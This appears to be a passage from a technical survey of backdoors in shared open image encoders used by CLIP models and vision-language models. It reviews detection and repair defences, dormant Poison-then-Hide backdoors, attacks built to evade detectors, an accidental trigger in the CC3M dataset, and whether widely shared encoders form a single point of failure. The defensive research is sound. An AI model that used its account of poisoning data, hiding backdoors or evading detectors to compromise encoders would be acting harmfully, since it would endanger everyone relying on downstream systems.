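CLIP-Inspector (2026) is a more specialized detector, designed for prompt-tuned CLIP, where a developer freezes the encoders and trains only the numerical form of the class descriptions. It reconstructs a trigger with images from outside the model's task and can then use that trigger to repair the model. Its main result so far for fully fine-tuned encoders comes from the Poison-then-Hide tests below.

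CLIP's text encoder can also have a backdoor, which a word in the prompt activates and a search over pixels cannot find. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that a trigger word makes the internal vectors of all the words in a prompt unusually similar. Their detector, AMDET, searches for a vector that has this effect when inserted into ordinary prompts. It needs 4,000 prompts and a related model that the defender assumes is clean, such as OpenAI's original CLIP.

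In a test on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders, AMDET detected 89% of the backdoored ones, and 92% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. The results for CLIP imply that it also flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP models. That would be a problem in practice, where backdoored models are presumably rare. If 10 out of 1,000 CLIP models had a backdoor, AMDET would detect about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 130 clean models.

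Some false alarms may be hard to avoid, because clean models can have similar weaknesses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found such a vector even in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which has no known planted backdoor, and compared it to a universal adversarial perturbation. AMDET tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural weaknesses by varying the vector slightly and checking how the loss changes. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor, but is irregular around a natural weakness.

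### Screening pictures at use

A developer who has to use a suspicious encoder can try to reject pictures that carry a trigger. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct pictures from the encoder's feature vectors. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the features of a truck, the decoder should produce something unlike the cat, so DeDe rejects pictures with a large reconstruction error. DeDe needs clean pictures to train the decoder, but they don't have to come from the pretraining data.

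BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, needs no clean data. It divides a picture into 256 patches, covers them one by one in random order and computes a feature vector after each step. A clean picture's vector changes gradually, whereas a triggered picture's jumps once too much of the trigger is covered. BackdoorIDS groups the vectors from the first three quarters of the sequence by distance and rejects the picture if they form more than one cluster. The distance threshold for separating clusters depends on the spread of the first five vectors, multiplied by a constant that the defender sets higher for large pretrained models.

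Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several attacks. One attack, DRUPE, is a variant of BadEncoder that makes the features of triggered images harder to distinguish from those of clean images. Each cell gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy, except in the last row, where a caption score replaces accuracy. Every rejected clean image counts as an error.

| Attack | Encoder and task | No defense | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
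|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18, house numbers | 99.48% / 79.11% | 10.90% / 63.96% | 4.53% / 65.69% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34, traffic signs | 83.05% / 74.99% | 19.78% / 44.36% | 7.59% / 55.95% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.61% / 57.48% | 36.68% / 42.32% | 6.92% / 42.49% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 99.99% / 61.39% | 44.84% / 44.46% | 4.12% / 46.92% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, captions | 99.00% / 85.3 | 93.00% / 59.7 | 3.00% / 68.7 |

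BackdoorIDS kept the ASR below 8% in every case, but it also rejected 17% to 28% of clean pictures, which lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points. If one picture in 1,000 had a trigger, the CLIP transformer's users would see about 257 false alarms for each real one. Huang and colleagues report that BackdoorIDS can bring false alarms close to zero, and still catch more triggers than the older methods, if it bases the cluster distance on more than five vectors. The high false alarm rates in the main results are therefore partly due to the choice of settings. With LLaVA, screening takes about 3.2 seconds per picture, which adds a third to the model's response time.

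DeDe's results vary much more. It caught 89% of the triggered house numbers but only 7% of BadVision's triggered photographs. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) also found that DeDe performed poorly, which they attribute to the size of the pictures. Their pictures were 224 pixels wide, while DeDe's original tests used 64. Larger pictures are harder to reconstruct, so clean ones also have large errors. This explanation fits the results of Huang and colleagues, since house-number pictures are small. How closely DeDe's training images match the encoder's own data may also matter.

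DEFUSE compares what images show rather than their pixels. The defender fine-tunes a pretrained image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to produce a picture from the suspicious encoder's feature vector for an image. A reference encoder, DINOv2, is then used to measure whether the generated picture shows the same kind of thing as the original. If the original shows a dog, the generated dog can have a different pose, but a banana is a sign of a backdoor. DEFUSE needs clean images to train the generator, although adding up to 30,000 triggered images to the training set hardly affected the method.

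Chen, Gui and colleagues tested DEFUSE on seven attacks against ResNet-18 and CLIP encoders. It found 93.4% of the pictures with BadEncoder's trigger, and 84.3% of the pictures it flagged had the trigger. For the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis, the figures were 98.0% and 92.3%. DEFUSE did worst on CTRL, an attack that hides its trigger in high image frequencies, with 75.5% and 77.0%. The test seems to have had equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, because the weakest detectors were right about half the time. If so, DEFUSE wrongly flagged about 17% of clean pictures in the BadEncoder test, much the same as BackdoorIDS.

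### Correcting the picture or its feature vector

Rejecting a picture leaves the user without an answer, so some defenses try to remove the trigger's effect instead. CLIPGuard, by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, looks for the trigger by covering one grid cell of the picture at a time and recording which cells change the feature vector most when covered. It then outlines the objects or shapes in those areas with a segmentation model, fills in each one to match its surroundings, and measures how far the feature vector moves and how much the picture's similarity to its best-matching descriptions drops. If a weighted sum of these two measurements is high enough, CLIPGuard keeps the filled-in version.

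CLIPGuard needs neither clean data nor access to the weights, but its thresholds must suit the dataset. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested seven types of trigger on CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, using STL10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They report an ASR as low as 1.05% and clean accuracy of up to 86.34%. These are best cases, and a user may not get both at once. The method also seems better suited to patches than to patterns over the whole picture, because removing such a pattern means replacing most of the image. An ordinary object can also have a large effect on the feature vector, so the method may paint over the object the user wanted to identify.

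DEFUSE can also serve as a purifier. The defender adds noise to the incoming picture, has the generator rebuild it, and passes on the result. This reduced the ASR from 95.2% to 8.0% for the caption attack and from 88.9% to zero for BadCLIP, but accuracy rose only from zero to 22.0% and 28.4%, respectively. These must be accuracies on triggered pictures, since they started at zero while the encoders' clean accuracy was about 60% before the defense. Most triggered pictures were therefore still misclassified after purification, though rarely as the attacker intended.

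The Platonic Defense corrects the feature vector without changing the picture. It builds on the observation that large encoders trained independently tend to represent the same pictures as similar. Chen, Dong and colleagues use this tendency to check a suspect encoder against trusted ones. If two trusted encoders represent a picture as a cat and the suspect encoder represents it as a truck, something is probably wrong with the suspect encoder.

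The defender trains a network to assign an energy E to the suspicious encoder's vector $z^s$ together with the trusted encoders' vectors $z^r$. The energy should be low when all the vectors come from the same picture and high when $z^s$ comes from a different one. For the ideal energy function, Chen, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{different pictures}}[E]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{same picture}}[E]\ \ge\ I(Z^s;Z^r)$$

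where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the trusted vectors reveal about the suspicious one. The more the encoders agree on clean pictures, the easier it is to notice disagreement. However, the theorem covers vectors from randomly mismatched pictures, while an attacker chooses the target. A picture that already resembles the target class would presumably be harder to detect. To correct a vector, a related network moves it step by step toward one that fits the trusted encoders' view of the picture.

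This defense requires clean images and trusted encoders. Chen, Dong and colleagues used part of ImageNet for the images, and SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 as the encoders. They tested the defense on seven attacks against a vision transformer trained on images alone. Correction reduced the average ASR from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defense. On CLIP, the average ASR after correction was zero, with 64.03% clean accuracy and 54.80% accuracy on triggered images.

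The defense recovers the right answer for far more triggered pictures than DEFUSE did, but it relies on the trusted encoders to do so. If the backdoor has replaced a cat's features with a truck's, the information that the picture contains a cat can come only from those encoders. They may also account for the small gain in clean accuracy. A developer who has SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 could build the classifier on one of them instead. The defense makes more sense when the suspicious encoder would be hard to replace, for instance because a finished product depends on its feature vectors.

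### Retraining the encoder

Repairing the encoder's weights adds no computation when the model is used, and should protect every model built on the encoder afterwards. Full fine-tuning removes some backdoors. CleanCLIP strengthens this effect by training the model to match each picture with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself, as well as matching clean pictures with their captions. Learning about pictures separately from captions weakens the link between a trigger and the target's description.

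CleanCLIP needs clean image–caption pairs for its extra training, which can lower accuracy on clean inputs. In the attack tests, CleanCLIP nearly removed BadEncoder's zero-shot backdoor, but the BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ backdoors largely survived.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. In the version of MIMIC that Jin and colleagues tested, the suspicious encoder learns to produce the same feature vectors as a clean reference encoder and to respond most strongly to the same areas of the picture in several internal layers. Layers that share more information with the final output get more weight. MIMIC needs no labels, but the quality of the repair depends on the reference, and a developer who has a good clean encoder may have little need for the suspicious one.

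TSC, by Peng and colleagues, requires no second encoder. It uses the fact that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If one neuron detects edges and its neighbor detects colors, a developer can swap them, along with their outgoing connections, without changing the network's output. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks would usually produce a network that works badly, because each of the two neurons would detect a mixture of edges and colors.

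TSC first reorders the neurons of the backdoored network to make a copy whose weights are as different as possible. It then trains a curve between the original weights $\theta_A$ and the reordered weights $\theta_B$:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_{AB}+t^2\,\theta_B$$

Training changes only $\theta_{AB}$, so that every point on the curve should work well on clean images. The two ends are still backdoored, but the network in the middle has had to relearn its clean behavior from training data that doesn't teach it the backdoor. Peng and colleagues select a point near the middle, then train another curve from there back toward the original network to recover accuracy.

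To use TSC, the defender needs a small share of clean training images and the encoder's original training procedure, such as SimCLR's or CLIP's. Peng and colleagues report that TSC removes backdoors from both kinds of encoder. Their theory shows only that the repair raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered images. The loss itself may not rise, so the defender still needs to test whether the backdoor is gone.

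### Poison-then-Hide as a hard case

A dormant backdoor is hard for all these methods to handle because it is inactive when the encoder is released. Jin and colleagues tested seven defenses against Poison-then-Hide, mostly with a ResNet-50 on RESISC.

DECREE flagged none of the five backdoored encoders, either as they were released or after fine-tuning had activated the backdoor. The pattern it reconstructed did not resemble the real trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models, but the real target was not among the five classes it found most suspicious, so it may have flagged the model by chance. Neither method flagged any of ten clean models.

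The most important measure of a repair is the ASR after another round of ordinary fine-tuning. The next table includes fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of the later layers, on the theory that a backdoor uses parts the encoder doesn't need for clean images.

| Repair | Applied to | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Released encoder | 0.01% | – | 87.05% |
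| Fine-pruning | Released encoder | 0.01% | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-pruning | Fine-tuned model | 87.05% | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released encoder | 0.01% | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Fine-tuned model | 87.05% | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released encoder | 0.01% | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Fine-tuned model | 87.05% | 2.89% | 25.06% |

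Jin and colleagues write that MIMIC reduces the ASR below 4% on all the backdoored models. This is misleading for the released encoder, which already had an ASR of 0.01% before the repair. A low rate there shows only that the backdoor is still inactive. The last column gives a fairer view, which in one respect is more favorable to MIMIC. The victim ends up with an ASR of 87% without a repair and about 20% with MIMIC and a truly clean reference.

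The much-quoted rebound to 47% came from a test in which the defender had no clean reference and used a pruned encoder instead. That result is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±25 points over five runs. Even so, a defender who measured the ASR right after the repair would have been badly wrong in most of these cases. Fine-pruning shows the same problem. It cut the fine-tuned model's ASR to 20%, but it also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%, and the training that restored accuracy brought back much of the backdoor.

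MARTINI, a 2026 defense, reconstructs a trigger and then trains the model to give correct labels when the trigger is present. Here it lowered accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% and left the ASR at almost 100%. After clean fine-tuning the ASR was still 81.50%. The starting accuracy and ASR are identical to those of the encoder before the attackers hid the backdoor, so Jin and colleagues may have tested MARTINI on that version, although they describe the model as fine-tuned.

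DeDe barely distinguished triggered pictures from clean ones. It lowered the ASR from 87% to 17.68%, but did so by rejecting most pictures, including 79% of the clean ones. Of the triggered pictures it accepted, 95.56% still reached the target class. Dividing 17.68% by 95.56% shows that it accepted about 18.5% of triggered pictures, compared with 21.2% of clean ones. For CLIP, the same calculation gives 10.6% and 11.1%.

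CLIP-Inspector, which Jin and colleagues adapted from prompt-tuned to fully fine-tuned models, was the exception. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. Its repair left an ASR of 2.15%, about the same as guessing among 45 classes, and a clean accuracy of 95.07%. In their test of DeDe, CLIP models with the same attack had an accuracy of 95.10% and an average ASR of 53% before filtering, so the repair barely reduced accuracy.

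This is the best result of all the tests, but Jin and colleagues don't report CLIP-Inspector's false-alarm rate on clean CLIP models or the attack success rate after another round of fine-tuning, when the other repairs failed. The method also works only on CLIP, so it would not have helped the developers who downloaded the ResNet-50.

### Attackers who know the defense

A detector may work well on existing attacks because they weren't designed to evade it. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE against an attack trained to avoid it. The smallest pattern DECREE could find covered 14% of the picture, above its threshold of 10%, so it missed the backdoor. However, the attack's ASR on STL10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues see a basic conflict between making triggered images resemble the target and keeping them different from one another. BadVision escaped DECREE and still had an ASR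 of at least 98%, which suggests that this conflict doesn't always weaken an attack as much.

BackdoorIDS had its lowest detection rate, 82.75%, against DRUPE, an attack that aims to make triggered features hard to distinguish from clean ones. Its rate against the other attacks was at least 93%. Part of that drop was harmless, because the backdoor worked on only 49% of the triggered pictures that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 90% of those it caught.

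Chen, Gui and colleagues tested DEFUSE on pictures altered to make the generated image look more like the original. DEFUSE then gave a triggered picture a more suspicious score than a clean one with probability 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding random noise to the pictures raised this probability to 0.90. An attacker could also prepare for the noise, but the researchers did not test this.

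AMDET held up better. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained backdoors to suppress the similarity between words that AMDET looks for, it still found 96% to 97% of them. This is encouraging for text encoders, but the test covers only one way of trying to evade the detector.

The Platonic Defense can fail if the attack also affects its trusted encoders. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested it with four trusted encoders and varied how many were affected. The ASR was zero when none were affected, and it stayed at zero when any one encoder other than SigLIP 2 was. It rose to 25.7% with only SigLIP 2 affected, 70.3% with SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, and 100% with all four. Adding trusted encoders evidently gives less protection than their number suggests, because the defense relies on some much more than on others.

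CLIP-Inspector needs the same kind of test. It detected Poison-then-Hide five times out of five, but that attack was not trained to evade it, so the result shows little about how well CLIP-Inspector would work against an attacker who expected it.

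## Are shared open encoders a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. The argument that open image encoders have become one has six premises:

1. A few encoders serve a large number of systems.
2. Builders use these encoders unchanged.
3. Someone can put a modified encoder, or poisoned training data, in the builders' path.
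4. Systems built on a backdoored encoder inherit the backdoor.
5. The usual checks miss it.
6. The attacker can show the trigger to a deployed system.

If all six hold for the same encoder, one act of tampering could affect many unrelated products. But the evidence of heavy reuse and the evidence of tampering mostly concern different files.

It is well established that models inherit backdoors from frozen encoders, but they do so much less reliably when builders fine-tune the encoder. Testing accuracy on clean images cannot reveal a backdoor, and the detector DECREE missed both BadVision and Poison-then-Hide. The other premises of the single-point-of-failure argument depend on how people share and use encoders.

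### How many systems share an encoder

Hugging Face is a model hub, a public website where people publish and download models. According to Hugging Face (2026), the site has more than 2 million public models, and the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. Several image encoders have very high download counts. The table lists versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, that the non-profit LAION published.

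| Encoder | Publisher | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 23.7 million | July 2026 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 6.4 million | August 2026 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | Google | 802,000 | August 2026 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION | 398,000 | April 2026 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | LAION | 22,700 | July 2026 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | Meta | 110,000 | March 2026 |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+/16 | Meta | 77,400 | March 2026 |

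The CLIP figures come from OpenAI's model cards for the smaller and larger models, and the SigLIP 2 figure comes from Google's *SigLIP 2 So400m*. The other figures come from LAION's page for ViT-g/14 and Hugging Face listings for OpenCLIP and DINOv3.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many systems use an encoder. Friedman (2026) points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they measure requests for files. An automated test that fetches CLIP every night adds 30 downloads a month without adding a product. Monthly downloads of CLIP ViT-L/14 also fell from 28.8 million in April 2026 to less than a quarter of that in August, and it is unlikely that three quarters of its users left in four months. But downloads can also understate reuse, since a company may download an encoder once and serve millions of people with it.

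People also use an encoder through models derived from it. FashionCLIP, a version of CLIP for clothing, had 2.44 million downloads in the April listing, far more than any of LAION's encoders in the table. A robotics project's copy of SigLIP 2, described in openEuler's *Model Card for SigLIP2 SO400M Patch14-384 (IB-Robot)*, is one of 33 fine-tuned versions listed for its base model, compared with five for LAION's ViT-g/14. Such lists leave out models whose uploaders don't name the model they started from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models with at least two rounds of derivation. Someone who downloads one of these may not know which encoder it began with.

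A few encoders are very popular, but nobody has a good count of the systems that depend on them. The encoders are also separate files, so tampering with CLIP ViT-B/32 would not affect a product built on SigLIP 2.

### Whether builders change it

Publishers often encourage builders to use encoders without fine-tuning them. Meta's model card for DINOv3, in the copy at *dinov3 vitl16 pretrain lvd1689m*, recommends fine-tuning only as a last resort, because the frozen features should already perform well. Google's card for SigLIP 2 lists use as a VLM's vision encoder among the intended uses. But OpenAI's card for CLIP puts any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope, so a company that uses CLIP in a product can't treat the model's release as OpenAI's assurance that it is safe for that use.

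VLM developers now follow several different practices:

| System | Image encoder | What happens to it in training | Would a backdoor carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | Frozen | Yes, unchanged |
| *Anticipate Before Acting*, a navigation model | SigLIP | Frozen | Yes, unchanged |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | SigLIP 2 | Apparently frozen | Probably unchanged |
| Muse Glimmer | Pretrained | Frozen | Yes, unchanged |
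| Qwen3-VL | Pretrained | Updated | Only if it survives the training |
| Kimi K3 | Its own | Trained from scratch with the language model | No |
| Gemma 4 12B | None | – | No |

*Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) freezes the projector as well as the encoder, so that the features the model learns to predict do not shift during training. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) combines SigLIP 2 with language models of three sizes and describes training only the projector and language model. Researchers also freeze encoders to compare them. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* does so in all 210 VLMs it builds from 70 encoders.

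*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the entries for Muse Glimmer, Qwen3-VL and Kimi K3, says that most VLMs still use a pretrained encoder. Its experiments suggest that this may change. The researchers trained VLMs with language models of up to 6.4 billion parameters and counted the computation for every stage, including the encoder's pretraining. An encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well as one pretrained separately on the same images. When encoder pretraining took 60% of the total computation, the VLM was clearly worse.

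This removes one reason to reuse an encoder, but only for developers who can afford to train their own. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained much smaller models on up to 40 billion tokens (pieces of text or image) and tested how well the models predicted digits that had to be read from a document. With a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, seeing the document raised accuracy from 62% to 90%. Without an encoder, the gain was 2 to 3 points. A randomly initialized copy of SigLIP 2's architecture did not help on document images in a run of 8 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 56 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, which may explain why their encoders caught up.

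Large companies can therefore move away from shared encoders more easily than small ones, so the systems that still depend on them will tend to come from builders with the least money for security testing. The move away from encoders also has exceptions. Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling without an encoder, but Brown and colleagues note that the later Inkling 2 Small has one.

### Malicious files and malicious weights

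A model file can harm its user through code or through its weights. Some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands that run when someone loads the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face. One of them gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. This is an ordinary software attack that doesn't depend on the model's outputs.

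The safetensors format prevents this kind of attack by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are also just numbers. A virus scan has a similar limit. Protect AI's *google / siglip-so400m-patch14-384* (2025) rates the files of Google's SigLIP, including its safetensors weights, as "Safe". Protect AI says its scanner detects threats in model files. The rating is useful to know before loading the encoder, but it isn't evidence of how the encoder would respond to a trigger.

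In the best-known case of impersonation with altered weights, a July 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to give a false answer about the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from the name of the real developer, EleutherAI. The demonstration showed that someone could publish altered weights under a misleading name, but it did not involve an image encoder or a trigger.

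Copies of encoders are common on the hub, and there is usually nothing suspicious about them. H588's copy of SigLIP, *siglip so400m patch14 384*, had 9 downloads in a month, and JONNYVERSE's copy of CLIP, *clip vit base patch32*, had 30. There is no sign that anyone tampered with either. Their low counts show how hard it would be for a fake copy to reach many victims. The official CLIP ViT-B/32 had almost 800,000 times as many downloads as JONNYVERSE's copy. An attacker would have to trick people into choosing the fake. Wang and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker could do this through URL hijacking, but they don't present it as something that had happened.

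No one has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in an image encoder outside research. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if people routinely tested encoders with methods that reliably found backdoors.

Poisoned data could reach an official encoder without any impersonation. Curators of web-scale datasets typically keep a list of links rather than the images. If a website's domain expires, somebody else can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Many links do expire. In 2025, researchers tried to download Conceptual Captions, the 3-million-pair dataset that Carlini and Terzis had poisoned in their experiments, and could get only 2.3 million pairs.

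### The birthday cake in OpenCLIP

While developing a way to find poisoned images before training the final model, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found what they consider an accidental backdoor in the same dataset, also known as CC3M. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, they train CLIP on the suspicious data and then look for images whose feature vectors have unusually distant neighbors.

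The method works because poisoned images are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 2,048 images contains on average only 0.2 of them. A poisoned image in the batch will therefore usually have only clean images as neighbors, and these are far away because the trigger has moved its vector to a separate region. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image q to its kth nearest neighbor. A simple outlier score is

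$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbors o. The score is close to 1 if q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbors' and higher if q is isolated. Huang and colleagues used k = 16. For CC3M they used a refined score called DAO, which raises each ratio to a power that depends on the local geometry of the data.

They ranked the images in the original dataset, without adding any poison, and looked through the highest-scoring ones by hand. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were very similar pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." These appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack used 300 pairs, less than half as many, so there were enough cake pictures to have a comparable effect.

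Huang and colleagues then searched for a trigger in both their own CLIP model, trained on CC3M, and a ResNet-50 released by OpenCLIP. They adapted Neural Cleanse to look for a pattern and a mask that bring any image's vector close to the cake caption's, with penalties for a large or irregular mask. The search started from one of the cake pictures and produced a cake-like pattern for both models. When they added the patterns to ImageNet test images, the zero-shot ASR was 92.38% for their own model and 98.92% for OpenCLIP's. ImageNet has no birthday-cake class, so success presumably means the classifier preferred the cake caption to the ordinary class descriptions.

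To test whether such a search could find a strong pattern for any caption, Huang and colleagues repeated it twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. The resulting patterns had ASRs of only 45.37% and 13.09%. But these searches started from random pixels, whereas the cake search started from a picture of a cake. A search that started from a picture of a shark might have done much better.

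The search also begins with a plain picture of a birthday cake, because the mask initially replaces the whole image. Any good CLIP model should match that picture to a caption about a birthday cake. If the final pattern still covers much of the image, a high ASR may reflect correct recognition of the cake. Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the image the final pattern covers. A better control would be to add the same pattern to images and classify them with a CLIP model trained without the 798 pairs.

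The link between CC3M and the OpenCLIP model is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says the backdoor in CC3M was trained into a popular OpenCLIP model, but that model was trained on a different dataset, CC12M. The model could have learned the association from similar cake pictures there, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many of these pictures CC12M contains.

Even with these doubts, the case is relevant to shared encoders because hundreds of nearly identical pairs entered a standard dataset, and researchers noticed them only when they looked for outliers. An attacker's pairs might have entered just as easily. But there is no evidence that anyone planted the cake pictures, and the result doesn't show that an attacker could choose the behavior. Here the trigger and the target have the same meaning. An attacker would want a trigger that makes a model classify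 a stop sign as something else, which would be harder to explain as ordinary recognition. The experiment also tested only zero-shot classification, so it is not evidence that a VLM built on the OpenCLIP model would have the same fault.

### Showing the trigger to a deployed system

To use a backdoor, an attacker must get the trigger into an image that the system processes. This is easy if the system accepts pictures from the public, as an image search engine or a content filter does. It is much harder if the pictures come from a hospital's own scanner. For a camera on a robot or a car, the attacker needs a physical trigger, such as the blue mug in the INFUSE experiments, and access to the place where the robot or car operates.

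Exposure also depends on the kind of trigger, since a website that compresses uploads may destroy a faint one. Systems that share an encoder can therefore inherit the same backdoor but differ greatly in how exposed they are. An accidental trigger requires no attacker, since users may upload the relevant picture by chance.

### A hundred systems with one encoder

Suppose there are 100 systems, each encoder has a 1% chance of being compromised, and every system built on a compromised encoder fails when its input contains the trigger. The results below compare the case where all the systems share one encoder with the case where each has its own and the encoders are compromised independently of one another.

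| | One shared encoder | 100 separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected systems | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that at least 10 are affected | 1% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | 1% | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

If each encoder has a 1% chance of being backdoored, the expected number of compromised systems out of 100 is 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether they share one encoder or each use a separate one. Sharing therefore doesn't make the average system less safe, but it changes how many are compromised at once. With separate encoders, at least one system is probably compromised, but rarely more than a few. If all 100 systems share an encoder, there is a 99% chance that none are compromised and a 1% chance that all of them are.

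If each failure does the same amount of harm however many others occur, the expected harm is the same with shared or separate encoders. Sharing is worse when failures do more harm together, for instance when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If each encoder has a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, two content filters with separate encoders are both compromised with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With a shared encoder the probability is 1 in 100, so the second filter adds no protection against this kind of failure.

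To see how large the effect can be, let the total cost be the square of the number X of affected systems. With a shared encoder, the expected cost is 0.01 × 100² = 100. With separate encoders it is

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2]=\mathrm{Var}(X)+(\mathbb{E}[X])^2=0.99+1=1.99$$

Sharing is then about 50 times as costly, although the expected number of affected systems is the same.

The best argument for sharing an encoder is that people can examine one encoder much more thoroughly than 100 separate ones. If each of the 100 developers has a week for security testing, together they could spend 100 weeks on the shared encoder. Suppose this lowers its chance of being compromised from 1% to 0.1%. The expected number of affected systems falls to 0.1, so sharing is better on that measure. If harm is instead measured as the square of the number of affected systems, the expected harm falls to 10, which is still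 higher than the 1.99 for separate encoders. Testing would have to lower the chance to about 0.02% to make the two equal.

An encoder's provider can inspect the training data, so it has ways to vet the encoder that users lack. In tests by Huang and colleagues, scanning CC3M for poisoned pairs took 15 minutes on four processors, not counting the initial training. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest suspicion scores and retraining a ResNet-50 lowered the attack success rate of most triggers below 1% and hardly affected clean accuracy. The method was less reliable with a vision transformer. When the trigger appeared only on pictures whose captions already named the target, the method ranked a poisoned image above a clean one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

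The benefit depends on someone testing the encoder, and each developer may assume that somebody else must have checked a model with 23 million downloads a month. More testing also helps only if the tests can detect the backdoor. A widely shared encoder is a more attractive target, so attackers may put more effort into compromising it, which could raise the 1%.

The example exaggerates the difference in other respects. Separate encoders are not fully independent if their providers use the same web data, and the systems that share an encoder will not all fail. If only 40 of them keep it frozen and have the attacker's target among their classes, a compromise might affect 40 systems instead of 100, which would still be a large common failure.

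### Untrusted sources and unforeseen tasks

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that BadEncoder applies only to encoders from untrusted sources, which is a serious objection to the usual argument that shared encoders are a single point of failure. The encoders with millions of downloads are on the official pages of OpenAI, Google and Meta, while the easiest attack is to republish a modified copy, which few people may download. The fact that CLIP is popular and anyone can upload a fake copy does not show that an attacker can reach CLIP's users.

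The argument works only if an attacker can compromise the official encoder. The attacker could plant training data, take over the publisher's account, work for the publisher, or be the publisher. The cake pictures make planted training data more believable, but it is unclear whether a few hundred pairs would be enough at the scale of OpenAI's CLIP, and a provider may filter its data. The other routes are familiar from ordinary software, and they would give the attacker control over the weights, which attacks like BadVision need.

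A different kind of limit is that the attacker must foresee a class that the downstream task will include. Wang and colleagues call TransTroj task-agnostic, but they define success only for tasks that include the target class. This limit hardly applies to VLMs, which have no fixed list of classes. The attacker that Liu and Zhang describe doesn't need to know anything about the VLM or its tasks.

The case for calling shared encoders a single point of failure is therefore strongest for systems, particularly VLMs, that keep an official encoder frozen and accept images from strangers. It is weakest for specialized classifiers whose builders fine-tune the encoder and control the source of their images.

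### What signatures and provenance records prove

Developers can at least check that they have the encoder they meant to download by comparing its checksum, a short string computed from the file, with the expected one. With a secure method such as SHA-256, any change to the file almost certainly changes the checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. For example, *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* is an unofficial copy of the encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, and the accompanying download tool verifies the file's SHA-256 checksum. This check shows that the file matches OpenAI's original only if the expected checksum comes from OpenAI or another trusted source, because an attacker who publishes a modified file can publish its checksum too.

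A publisher creates a digital signature for a file with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The developer still has to know that the key belongs to the right company and that nobody has stolen it.

A provenance record describes how the provider made the encoder, including which data, code and earlier model it used. If the provider signs the record, developers can verify who wrote it and that no one has changed it since, but the signature doesn't show that the record is true.

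| Threat | Checksum from the real provider | Signature with the real provider's key | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy on another site | Detects it | Detects it | Helps identify the original |
| Hijacked official page | Fails if the attacker replaces the checksum too | Detects it unless the attacker has the key | Helps only if the attacker cannot forge it |
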